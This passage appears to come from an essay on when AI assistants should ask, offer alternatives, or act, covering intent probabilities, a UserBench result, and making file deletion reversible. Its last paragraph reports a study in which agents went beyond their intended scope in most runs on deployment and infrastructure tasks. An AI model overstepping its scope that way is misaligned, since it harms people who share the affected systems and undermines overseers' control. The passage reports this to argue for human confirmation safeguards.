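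Offering two versions works well when two intents account for most of the probability and each version is easy to produce. In the earlier paper-summary example, the user was a student with probability 0.80 and a specialist with probability 0.19, so writing a summary for each would suit her 99% of the time. If a poor summary does no harm, offering both is better than asking a question that reduces the value of the answer by 0.2, as long as having to read the second version reduces it by less than 0.19. In UserBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 when it could recommend several options instead of one, although it discovered fewer of the traveller's preferences. The test counted only the best option and ignored the effort of reading the rest, so it overstates the benefit. Two versions also suit the man with the bakery, who can react to drafts before he can describe what he wants, though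 the choice of drafts will influence what he comes to like.

Neither approach helps much with deleting files, but the assistant can make the deletion reversible. If it moves the old backups to a folder that it will empty in 30 days, a user who notices a mistake before then loses only a few minutes. This lowers L from 9 or more to nearly 0, and the threshold for acting without asking from 0.98 to about 0.80. An assistant that is 85% sure can then move the files and tell the user what it moved.

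Some actions have no reversible version. An agent can't take back an email once someone has read it, and a change to a shared system can affect other people immediately. Ji and colleagues found that agents went beyond the intended scope in 60% of test runs on tasks that involved controlling live deployments and traffic, and in 77% on those that involved controlling infrastructure and monitoring. On the other kinds of task, where the agent had to change a single object, the rate was 14% to 38%. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared systems and having the operating system block destructive commands until someone confirms them, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.
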